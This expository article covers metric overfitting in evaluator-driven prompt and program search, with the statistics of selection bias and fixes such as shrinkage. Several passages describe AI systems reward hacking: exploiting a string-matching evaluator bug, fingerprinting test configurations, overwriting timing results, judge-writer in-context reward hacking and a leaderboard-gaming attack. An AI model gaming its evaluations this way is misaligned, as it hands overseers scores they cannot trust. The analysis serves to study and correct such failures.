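# Metric overfitting in automated prompt optimization and evaluator-driven program search

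## How evaluator-driven search works and how a metric gets overfitted

Evaluator-driven search improves a text by trial and error. A language model writes new versions, an automatic procedure scores them, and the best-scoring versions become the starting point for the next attempt. The text can be a prompt (the instructions a language model receives ahead of its input), a piece of software, or a program that builds a mathematical object such as an arrangement of circles in a square. The method is usually called automated prompt optimization when applied to prompts, and program search or program evolution when applied to code. It developed from about 2022 and is now used commercially. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report on the company's own system, lists work on chip design and database storage at Google, and a doubling of training speed for a large model at the payments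 firm Klarna.

Evaluator-driven search maximizes a score that stands in for the quality its user wants. Metric overfitting occurs when the score rises more than that quality does.

### The loop, on 16 messages

Suppose a company wants a language model to sort customer messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". Someone labels 16 messages by hand and writes a first prompt, "Decide whether this message is urgent." (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

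The *evaluator* is the automatic procedure that turns a prompt into a score. Here it runs the sorting model on each of the 16 messages, compares the replies with the labels and returns the share that match. It also contains a small *verifier*, the part of an evaluator that checks whether a submission is valid or correct. This one gives a zero to any prompt over 300 words. The 16 messages form the *selection set*, because the search uses the scores on them to choose which prompts to keep. Papers on prompt optimizers usually use the term "validation set" instead.

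The first prompt gets 10 of 16 right. That makes it the *incumbent*, the best so far, which any newcomer has to beat. Then the loop starts:

1. Propose. Another language model, the *proposer*, reads the incumbent and a description of the task and writes three new prompts. Each of them is a *candidate*.
2. Score. The evaluator runs all three. They get 9, 12 and 11.
3. Keep. The search stores the prompt that got 12, which becomes the new incumbent.
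4. Show. The next request to the proposer contains the kept prompts with their scores, perhaps along with the messages that the sorting model got wrong, and asks for something better.

After twenty rounds the search has tried sixty candidates, and the winner gets 15 of 16, or 94%. The company then labels 200 more messages that played no part in the search. On this *held-out set* the winner gets 79% and the original prompt 65%. The winner's *inflation*, its selection score minus its held-out score, is about 15 points. The search log shows a gain of 31 points over the original prompt, but the held-out gain is 14 points, less than half as much. The difference between the two gains, about 17 points, is the search's *overstatement*.

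The standard mathematical statements of the problem already contain the gap. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, set out to maximize the average of a metric μ over a finite training set D. In simplified notation, for a prompt p:

(1/|D|) · Σ μ(p, x), summed over the items x in D

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, instead set out to maximize the expected metric over T, the whole distribution of tasks that the system will meet:

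E[μ(p, x)], with x drawn from T

A program can compute the average over D but not the expectation over T, so Agrawal and colleagues' optimizer also ends by returning the candidate with the best average on a finite selection set. Using either expression as the objective assumes that μ measures what the user cares about.

### The systems

Real systems differ mainly in what they search over and in how much of the evaluation flows back to the proposer.

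*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which searches over single instructions. A language model reads a few example inputs and outputs and guesses what instruction could have produced them. The evaluator then scores each guess by how often a target model following it gives the right answer, or by the probability that model assigns to the right answer. To save money, APE tests every candidate on a small random subset of examples and tests only the promising ones further. An iterative version generates variants of the high scorers, but the top instruction tended to stay the same from one stage to the next. By default, APE therefore runs a single round, and the model that proposes instructions gets no feedback from the scores.

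*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which feeds the evaluator's scores back to the proposer. At each step, the proposer receives a few example questions and a list of earlier instructions with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, and writes up to eight new instructions. The evaluator measures accuracy on a small training set. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With Google's PaLM 2-L model, that instruction scored 80.2% on the test questions, against 71.8% for the hand-written "Let's think step by step," so a search against a small training set can find real improvements.

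MIPROv2 is part of DSPy, an open-source library for building programs out of several language-model calls. It searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples for each call, and its evaluator is a metric the user supplies, averaged over a validation set. The proposer writes a batch of instructions at the start. A statistical model then picks which combination to try next, normally on a minibatch of 35 items. Every five trials, MIPROv2 runs the combination with the best average so far on the full validation set. The scores go to the statistical model but not back to the proposer. At the end, MIPROv2 returns the combination that scored highest on the full validation set.

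GEPA, the optimizer of Agrawal and colleagues, also searches over prompts. It splits the training data into feedback items and selection items. In each iteration, it runs an existing candidate on a few feedback items. The proposer then reads the full record of the run rather than only a score, including text from the evaluator such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt. If the rewrite beats its parent on those items, GEPA adds it to the pool and runs it on the whole selection set. GEPA draws parents from the candidates that do best on at least one selection item, which keeps some variety in the pool. The proposer never reads the selection items' records, but GEPA uses their scores to choose both the parents and the final prompt.

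This line of work on program search starts with Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with graphs. FunSearch changes a short Python program that generates the graph, whereas a classical search would add or remove one edge at a time. The evaluator then runs the program and scores the resulting graph. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 to 20 lines against a single metric, and it needed millions of samples from small language models.

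*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented the successor, which evolves whole code files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a sampler that assembles the prompt, Gemini models that write programs, evaluators that run them, and a database that selects programs for future prompts. The user normally supplies the evaluator as code, and an evaluation may take hours. For mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that *search for* an object. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. They also saw the system find loopholes in verifiers.

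*OpenEvolve* (2025) is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, released within days of AlphaEvolve's announcement. It also uses language models to improve code iteratively, guided by a score from the user's evaluator.

Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) aims to do the same with far fewer evaluations. It keeps an archive of scored programs and puts a parent program, its metrics, any text feedback and a few other programs into the proposer's prompt. It can choose the parent by ranking programs by score and picking rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). At α = 0 every program has the same chance; as α grows, the search approaches plain hill-climbing from the best program so far. The score depends on the task. For packing 26 circles into a square, it is the sum of the radii, with overlaps forbidden. For *scaffolds*, programs that arrange several language-model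 calls to solve a problem, it is accuracy on 30 competition maths questions over three runs. For programming contests, it is the score on the public tests.

### Three sources of an undeserved score

Back to the 16 messages, and to the ways a prompt could get 15 right without deserving it.

One cause is luck in a noisy measurement. Language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt may get 12 answers right on one run and 14 on the next. If the search runs the prompt only once, it may record the 14. Each measurement is unbiased, but the search picks the highest of many, and the highest is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck. Statisticians call this upward bias the *winner's curse*. It grows with the noise and with the number of candidates.

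The winning prompt may also fit the particular items it was scored on. Suppose it contains the rule "messages about invoices are not urgent", and the three invoice messages among the 16 all happen to fit that rule. Rerunning the prompt on these 16 messages doesn't reveal the problem, because the rule works on them every time, but it fails on new messages. This can happen without such an obvious rule, since a few of the sixty prompts will suit these 16 messages unusually well by chance. The winner's curse covers this case too. Program search has a cruder version called *fingerprinting*, where code checks for the exact configurations that the evaluator times and takes a special path for them.

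An *evaluator exploit* is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Suppose the scoring code only checks whether the reply contains the correct label. Because "not urgent" contains "urgent", a prompt that makes the model answer "not urgent" to everything gets 16 out of 16.

Rerunning the same items exposes luck, and testing on new items exposes both luck and fit. Neither exposes the exploit, because the constant answer also gets 200 out of 200 on the held-out messages when the same code scores them, so its inflation is zero. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that new inputs and a new evaluator solve different problems, because new inputs scored by the same biased judge can reveal memorized cases but still miss a shortcut that works on that judge for any input.

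### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the toy example, the regularity is that prompts which sort these 16 messages well also tend to sort other messages well. That probably holds for prompts that people write without looking at the scores, but the search puts pressure on it by relying on it sixty times.

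Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They discuss regulators and metrics in general, but also mention evolutionary selection, in which each generation of states comes from those selected in the previous round. Evaluator-driven search works in much the same way.

Their *regressional* variant has the simplest model, metric = goal + noise. A candidate with a very high metric probably has both a high goal value and large positive noise, so its goal value will predictably fall short of its metric. This happens with any inexact metric. Scoring well through luck in measurement is regressional Goodhart, more or less by definition.

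In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. The "not urgent" prompt is in such a region, because its score tracks string matching instead of the sorting ability that the score tracks among ordinary prompts. Fit to the items falls somewhere between the two variants. When a prompt happens to suit the 16 messages, the mismatch behaves like another noise term. Once the proposer starts writing rules for the failed messages it has been shown, the prompts no longer resemble those for which a small test was a decent guide, and the problem looks extremal.

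The *causal* variant covers interventions that break the link between metric and goal, including direct manipulation of the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. An evolved program that overwrites its own timing result also manipulates its metric, so some evaluator exploits are causal. The *adversarial* variant needs an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. A proposer that worked out the string-matching bug and wrote its prompt to exploit it would arguably qualify, though the loop doesn't require such a proposer.

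*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score for its likely noise. It calls the extremal kind harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply and often with little warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, and long tails favour the strong form. Exploits seem to produce long-tailed discrepancies, since they are rare among candidates but create a very large gap between metric and goal when they occur.

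### Reward hacking with fixed weights

Reward hacking is a term from reinforcement learning for when a model exploits a flaw in its reward. In that setting, training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical parameters) to earn more reward. In the searches described here, the proposer's weights don't change. The pressure to exploit flaws in the metric comes from selecting high-scoring candidates and from putting scores back into the proposer's prompt.

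Selection alone can overfit a metric, even if the generator never changes. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model produces n outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, true quality typically rises at first and then falls as selection gets stronger. Wahi gives a small example in which a generator has five possible outputs. The one with the highest score, 1.00, has a true value of only 0.10, and the generator produces it once in 200 draws on average. With a single draw, the expected true value is 0.31. With eight draws it rises to about 0.68, because selection is still mostly removing bad outputs and the top-scoring output is returned only 4% of the time (1 − 0.995⁸). With a thousand draws, that output is returned more than 99% of the time, and the expected true value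 falls to about 0.10. The decline is not inevitable. Wahi also notes that an evaluator that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so stronger selection does no systematic harm.

A metric can also be overfitted through the feedback a model receives. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model revise college application essays for five rounds while another copy scored them and gave advice. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of human readers and stayed there, while the human scores dropped in the last round, a result they called *in-context reward hacking*. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap came from the repeated exchange rather than from using a model as judge. The gap was smaller with GPT-4,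 and it shrank to statistical insignificance when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Fixed scoring code has no history to share, but its feedback can still mislead a model. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results in coding tasks where they could change their own code but not the tests, and even recent models often gave up correct programs to satisfy the wrong tests.

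Of the three sources of an undeserved score, the exploit best fits the term "reward hacking". It would be a stretch to call a lucky measurement a hack, because the candidate isn't exploiting anything.

Overfitting a metric doesn't require intent. If a proposer varied its prompts at random and one variant exploited a flaw in the evaluator, that variant would score highly, the search would keep it, and the next round would build on it. Wahi reports a production case in which a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for the model's written reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt contained the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

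## Estimating how far the best score overstates quality

In a single round of the loop, the evaluator scores K candidates on the same n items, and the search picks the highest scorer. If the items are fresh, meaning they played no part in writing or choosing anything so far, how much of the winner's apparent gain will disappear, on average, on new items?

How far the best score overstates quality depends on the noise in the scores, the number of candidates, and how much the candidates really differ in quality. A search log usually contains enough data for at least a rough estimate.

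### Equally good candidates

Suppose two prompts both have a true accuracy of 65%. Each measured score is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero. For any two numbers a and b,

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first term averages 65%. The second is positive when the two scores differ and zero otherwise. So the higher score averages more than 65%, even though neither prompt is better than that. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a paper on randomized experiments, gives the general version. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

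If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of K scores lies on average κ_K above the truth. This number is 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. The growth is slow, so most of the damage comes from the first few candidates. (The usual approximation √(2 ln K) is only good for large K. For four candidates it gives 1.67.)

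On 16 items, the score of a prompt whose true score is 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 16), or about 12 points. The best of four such prompts would score about 77% on average if their errors were independent. They aren't independent, because the prompts all answer the same 16 messages, and an easy batch raises all four scores together without helping one prompt beat another. A proper estimate uses only the part of the noise that differs between prompts.

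### The optimizer's curse

One name for this bias comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler cite related earlier work, including a 1971 paper on competitive bidding and a 1974 note on biased revenue estimates for investment projects. In the original "winner's curse", which has a similar mathematical structure, the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the costs.

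The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move apart, because estimation error is then less likely to determine which option scores best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that with three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for those last two cases because of a simulation error, so its figure understates the problem.

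The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse doesn't make picking the top scorer a bad decision. If all candidates have equally noisy scores and nothing else tells them apart, the top scorer is still the best choice, but its score tends to overstate its quality.

Berman and colleagues separate how far the score overstates the selected prompt's accuracy from how much accuracy is lost by selecting the wrong prompt. Suppose the selected prompt scored 75%, its true accuracy is 68%, and the best prompt in the round has a true accuracy of 70%. The score is 7 points above the selected prompt's true accuracy and 5 points above the best prompt's. The 2-point difference is the *regret*, the accuracy lost by picking the wrong prompt. Correcting the reported score can remove the 7-point overstatement without changing the regret.

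### Candidates that really differ

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt the calculation to prompts that compete on the same items. Let Δ_k be the true gain of candidate k over the incumbent. Its measured gain is

measured gain_k = Δ_k + c + η_k

The true gains Δ_k follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the *true spread*. The term c is an error that all candidates share, because they are all compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent scores low by chance on those items, every candidate looks better by the same amount. The term η_k is the candidate's own error, with variance v_cc/n.

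v_cc is half the variance of the item-by-item differences between two candidates' results, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance is halved because each difference contains the errors of both candidates. If two candidates are about equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items, the variance is about 0.10 and v_cc is about 0.05.

Two more quantities follow:

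σ_w² = s² + v_cc/n

h_w² = s² / σ_w²

Here σ_w is the total spread of the measured gains within a round, excluding the shared error. The *reliability* h_w² is the fraction of that variance due to true differences between candidates.

The derivation is short. Without the shared error, the measured gains are K independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_w, so the highest one lies on average σ_w κ_K above the average of its round. For normal variables, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead over that average is h_w² times its measured lead. The winner's real advantage over the average candidate is therefore h_w² σ_w κ_K on average, and the rest of its lead is noise:

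overstatement = (1 − h_w²) σ_w κ_K

The shared error averages zero on fresh items, so the winner's measured gain over the incumbent exceeds its true gain by this same amount. Animal breeders use the same relation, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' superiority their offspring will inherit.

### A worked example

Let K = 4, s = 2 percentage points and v_cc = 0.05. To work in points, multiply the variance v_cc by 100², which gives 500. With n = 16:

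1. The variance of a candidate's own error is 500/16 = 31.25, a standard deviation of 5.6 points.
2. The total variance σ_w² is 2² + 31.25 = 35.25, so σ_w is 5.94 points.
3. The reliability h_w² is 4/35.25 = 0.113.
4. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is 5.94 × 1.03 = 6.1 points.
5. The real part of that lead is 0.113 × 6.1 = 0.7 points.
6. The overstatement is 0.887 × 6.1 = 5.4 points.

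The same steps with more items give:

| | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-error variance (v_cc/n) | 31.25 | 7.81 | 1.95 |
| Total spread σ_w | 5.94 | 3.44 | 2.44 |
| Reliability h_w² | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Measured lead over the average candidate | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Real lead | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Overstatement | 5.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

So the smallest set produces the largest apparent lead, even though its winner is the weakest. Even with perfect measurement, the real lead would be only 2 × 1.03, or about 2.1 points, because the candidates don't differ by more than that.

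With a fixed budget of 256 evaluations, scoring four candidates on 64 items each gives the winner a real lead of 1.2 points over the average candidate and overstates its quality by 2.3 points. Scoring sixteen candidates on 16 items each gives the same real lead, but the overstatement is 9.3 points. The best score in the second search therefore looks 7 points better, even though its winner is no better relative to the average candidate.

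All of these leads are relative to the average candidate. If the average rewrite makes the prompt 5 points worse, the candidate that scores best on 16 items will on average score 1.1 points higher than the incumbent but actually be 4.3 points worse.

### Keeping only apparent improvements

In most searches, the round's winner must also beat the incumbent, a rule that Hu and Tang call greedy. The rule blocks many bad candidates, but luck raises the scores of the candidates that pass by more than the formula above implies.

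Suppose a candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by e, and the measurement error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation e. The candidate passes only if its error exceeds +e, which happens about 16% of the time. The average error in those cases, in standard deviations, is φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)), the normal density at 1 divided by the probability of exceeding 1, or about 1.53. The accepted candidate's gain is therefore overstated by about 1.53e on average, even though it wasn't chosen from among several candidates.

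With e = 5 points, the accepted candidates would have an average gain of 2.6 points in the search log, even though each is actually a loss of 5. The effect is strongest when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful proposal needs a lucky score to be accepted. If most proposals were large improvements, nearly all would be accepted, and the filter would hardly change the average.

### How the model compares with held-out scores

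Hu and Tang tested the model on runs in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks. The tasks were GSM8K, sorting questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), and sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77). In each round, the proposer was given the current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four rewrites. The loop chose among them using scores on 256 items, but the researchers also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items, which a normal search would not do. This gave them 55 to 152 rewrites per setting, each with a measured effect and a close estimate of its true effect.

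Most rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped; on the question-sorting task, 75 to 100% of first-round candidates did. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average effect was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to propose rewrites made little difference.

To test the formula, Hu and Tang repeatedly split the 600 items into a small simulated selection set and a remainder. They picked each round's winner on the selection set and compared its lead over the round's average on both parts. With 16 selection items, the winner's lead on the remainder was only 1 to 51% of its lead on the selection set across nine settings, which combined different models, tasks and inference software. The formula gives a ratio near zero when candidates barely differ. For the 7-billion-parameter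 model on the banking task, the true spread was 0.6 points, so choosing on 16 items is close to choosing at random.

The predicted ratio h_w² differed from the observed ratio by 0.064 on average, over selection sets of 8 to 256 items. The error fell to 0.034 when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the actual one. The normal version overestimated the ratio when a few rewrites performed very badly. Such rewrites increase the true spread, and therefore the calculated reliability, but they presumably never have a chance of being selected, and the rewrites that do are closer together in quality. Because the formula's inputs came from the same data as the observed ratios, the close match is better evidence for the form of the model than for its ability to forecast.

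Hu and Tang also ran a harder test on a separate set of ordinary greedy runs. They fixed μ and s in advance from pilot runs and predicted the overstatement for rewrites accepted in the first round, when the selection items were still fresh. With 16 items, the formula gave 6.0 points without the acceptance filter and 9.0 with it, and the observed average was 9.1. With 64 items, the formula with the filter gave 3.8, and the observed value was 3.2.

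Averaging hides large prediction errors in individual settings. On the banking task, the observed overstatement at 16 items was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and for the smallest model on question sorting it was 1.9 against 5.9. Each of those figures comes from only four to six accepted rewrites, so some scatter is unavoidable. The predictions seem accurate enough for judging whether a reported gain of 5 points could be mostly noise, but not for subtracting an exact amount from a single run's score.

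### Shrinkage

If a known fraction of a lead is noise on average, the obvious correction is to multiply the lead by the rest. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*:

corrected score = round average + h_w² × (measured score − round average)

In the worked example with 16 items, a winner that measured 6.1 points above its round's average gets credit for 0.7.

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is the general form of this. They put a prior distribution on the true values, combine it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and rank the options by posterior mean. An unbiased score is right on average for a given true value, but the search has to choose when only the scores are known. The posterior mean is the average true value given those scores. Since the scores also determine which candidate wins, the posterior mean needs no further correction for selection, provided that the prior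 and the noise model are right.

Shrinkage can change which prompt scores highest, as well as the scores themselves, if some scores are noisier than others. For example, prompts for a task might typically have accuracies around 65%, with a true spread of 4 points. One prompt gets 75% on 16 items and another gets 70% on 256. If we treat their errors as independent, the first score shrinks to about 66% and the second to about 68%, so the second prompt is the better choice. When all candidates answer the same items and have equal noise, shrinkage doesn't change their order.

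The method requires the true spread and the noise, and a search can estimate both if it stores its results item by item. It computes v_cc from the disagreements between candidates, then subtracts v_cc/n from the variance of the measured gains within rounds to get s². In Hu and Tang's runs at n = 16, the winners' average lead differed from the held-out average by 5.0 points, and shrinking the leads using this estimate brought the difference to within 0.6 points. The estimate is rough for a single run because it subtracts one noisy number from another of similar size. At 16 items, its standard deviation was 0.12 to 0.21, on a quantity between 0 and 1.

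*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight cycles of prompt optimization for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle, an optimizer proposed new system prompts, and the company tested one to three of them on real users for about 48 hours, measuring the share who came back the next day. Multiplying together the measured gains of the winning prompts gave a cumulative improvement of 29.4%. But the estimated true spread in gains across all 19 candidates was 1.88%, smaller than the typical measurement error of 3.05%. Shrinking each winner's gain towards the average of the 19 left between 12 and 43% of its distance from that average. This reduced the last winner's gain from 6.53% to 2.53% and the cumulative improvement from 29.4% to 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 22.7%.

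Every cycle measured its candidates on a new random assignment of users, so this is close to the fresh-items case. A simulation of the selection process, using the same fitted prior, gave an improvement of 11.1%. Retention in the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues don't count that as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways. Their interval treats the spread as known, although it was estimated from 19 noisy measurements. The calculation also treats the candidates' errors as independent, although candidates in the same cycle share a control group. Halving the reported gain is probably about right, but the estimate isn't accurate to a decimal place.

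Berman and colleagues also note that the estimated spread is unreliable with few candidates, and that shrinkage lowers a candidate's score too much if it really is far better than the rest. In their simulations with two treatments, no correction method was best in every case, and the winner's raw score had the least bias when the treatments differed a lot. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their own version of shrinkage had less bias and more accurate intervals than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

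### When to replace the incumbent

Shrinkage within a round gives a better estimate of the winner's lead over the other candidates. The winner may still not be worth adopting, since all of the candidates may be worse than the incumbent. Hu and Tang derive the rule that maximizes the expected true improvement of one round. It adopts the candidate with the largest posterior mean gain over the incumbent, if that gain is positive.

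The rule is simplest when the errors are independent, with variance e². The posterior mean is then μ + h²(measured gain − μ), where h² = s²/(s² + e²). Setting this to zero and solving for the measured gain gives a threshold:

τ* = −μ e² / s²

Suppose s is still 2 points but the average proposal lowers quality by 5 points (μ = −5). With 16 items, e² is 31.25 and the threshold is 5 × 31.25 / 4, or 39 points. A candidate would have to get at least seven more of the 16 items right than the incumbent, so in practice the search should adopt nothing. With 256 items, the threshold falls to 2.4 points. Greedy acceptance, which uses a threshold of zero, is optimal only if the average proposal is neutral. An ordinary significance test also sets a threshold (about 9 points here with 16 items, at the one-sided 5% level), but it doesn't account for how harmful proposals tend to be or how much they differ.

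If proposals help on average, as with the first rewrite of a poor instruction, the threshold becomes negative, and the rule can adopt a candidate that scored slightly worse. Hu and Tang didn't trust their estimates enough to allow this, so their experiments also required a positive measured gain. They added this requirement after an early version without it had adopted candidates that scored worse.

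The full rule for candidates that share an error has three parts:

posterior mean = μ + h_w² × (measured gain − round average) + [s² / (σ_w² + K e_c²)] × (round average − μ)

Here e_c² is the variance of the shared error. The last term is the evidence that this round's proposals are better than usual. It gets little weight when the shared error is large, because a good average may only mean that the incumbent was unlucky on these items. The Bayes rule therefore needs more information than shrinkage does. Comparing candidates with each other is enough to estimate s and v_cc, but not μ, the average true effect of a proposal. Hu and Tang estimated μ from pilot runs with a large evaluation set, with separate values for the first round and for later ones.

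Given that information, the Bayes rule improves single decisions. Hu and Tang replayed decisions from their fully scored runs, drawing fresh selection items each time. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes rule did better than greedy by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it replaced the incumbent less often, in 8% of decisions against 44% for greedy. Of its replacements, 59% were still harmful. Its advantage over greedy shrank to 0.08 points at 128 items, where the scores are accurate enough for greedy to avoid most bad replacements.

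McNemar's test is a simpler rule that uses only the items on which two prompts disagree and checks whether one prompt wins more of them than chance would explain. With a significance level tuned on pilot runs, it beat greedy by 0.68 points per decision, and Hu and Tang could not distinguish it from the Bayes rule at any size of selection set.

One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and the objection partly holds for prompts. When Hu and Tang took the prior from a different model on the same task, the Bayes rule still beat greedy by 0.88 points at 16 items. A prior from a different task also protected against greedy's losses, but the rule then did no better than McNemar's test at the 5% level, which needs no pilot. These results all concern single decisions on fresh items. Real searches usually reuse the same set every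 round, which *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) identifies as a separate source of optimism. In Hu and Tang's complete runs on a reused set, the better rules lost their advantage.

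## Reusing one selection set over many rounds

The company with 16 labelled messages would need 320 to give each of its twenty rounds a fresh set. It instead scores every round on the same 16. From the second round on, the scores are biased, even if the proposer never reads a message.

A prompt's score on fresh items is unbiased because its wording doesn't depend on which items are in the set. After a round of selection, the wording of new candidates does depend on these 16 messages, because the candidates are rewrites of an incumbent that was kept for scoring well on them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a general problem of data analysis. A standard correction for multiple testing covers a list of hypotheses fixed in advance, but not hypotheses chosen in response to earlier results on the same data.

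### Scoring well on random labels

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how severe overfitting to a reused selection set can become in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard scores them against hidden labels. The paper's attack on the leaderboard also works on a small scale.

Suppose 300 messages have labels chosen by coin toss, and the evaluator scores guesses on 100 of them without revealing which. No method can truly do better than 50%.

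1. Write 200 random lists of guesses for all 300 messages.
2. Submit each list and note only whether it gets at least half of the scored messages right.
3. Throw away the lists that don't. About 108 remain, with an average of 53.7 right answers out of 100.
4. For each message, take the majority vote of the remaining lists.

On a scored message, each vote is right slightly more than half the time, and the majority of 108 such votes is right about 78% of the time. On the other 200 messages, the majority is right 50% of the time. Picking the best of the 200 lists would have scored about 64%, so combining the lists roughly doubles the inflation.

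With k lists and n scored labels, the inflation from the vote grows like √(k/n), whereas the ordinary winner's curse grows only like √(ln k / n). Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 scored labels, using the scoring method of Kaggle, which hosts such competitions. The leaderboard score became strongly biased, while the votes did no better than chance on 8,000 other labels.

A proposer that merges the rules of several high-scoring prompts may do something similar to taking a vote over random guesses, since each prompt was kept partly because it suited the items in the selection set.

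### Bounds on the inflation

The attack uses one bit of information per list, at least half right or not. A search that compares one candidate per round with the incumbent reveals at least that much, because the next round starts from the winner. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, bounds the inflation in terms of k, the total number of bits revealed, and N, the number of items. If scores span a range B, then with probability at least 1 − β no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

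r = B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

The proof counts the candidates the search could reach. The evaluator can give at most 2^k different sequences of answers, and each sequence determines which candidates the proposer produces (once its own random choices are fixed). The search can therefore reach only about 2^(k+1) candidates, all determined before the items are drawn. The usual bound for a fixed list then applies to all of them at once, regardless of the proposer's intentions or skill.

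For ten rounds at one bit each, keeping r within a tenth of the score range at 95% confidence takes about 530 items. If the evaluator instead returns three full-precision numbers per round, k rises to 1,920 and the selection set needs about 67,000 items.

Gallego also proves a lower bound that grows at the same rate, √(k/N). The proof assumes that candidates can detect what kind of test instance they are running on and behave differently on each kind, an assumption he calls *richness*. More exactly, the instances fall into m equally common groups, and for any choice of groups, some candidate scores σ above a base level on the chosen groups and σ below it on the others.

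The attack then works on pairs of groups. For the first pair, it submits a program that does better on group 1 and worse on group 2, and compares it with a neutral program. The result shows which group has more items in the selection set. After repeating this for every pair, m/2 comparisons in total, the attack builds a final program that does better on whichever group in each pair has more items in the selection set. This program's true score is exactly the base level, because it gains on half the groups and loses on the other half. Its measured score is higher by at least (σ/8)·√(m/N) on average, provided that m is at most N/4. With 48 items, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, six comparisons guarantee an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Gallego's simulation gave 14.

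Code easily meets the assumption when the evaluator passes it the problem size and other settings, and language models wrote such special cases without being asked to in Gallego's experiments. If the instances come from a range so wide that no single value is likely, a program gains almost nothing by naming particular values, but it can still gain by sorting values into broad ranges. A prompt can probably do the same, since a rule about invoices divides messages by topic without naming any particular message. The lower bound applies to a deliberate strategy, though, and an ordinary proposer may inflate its scores far less.

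### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

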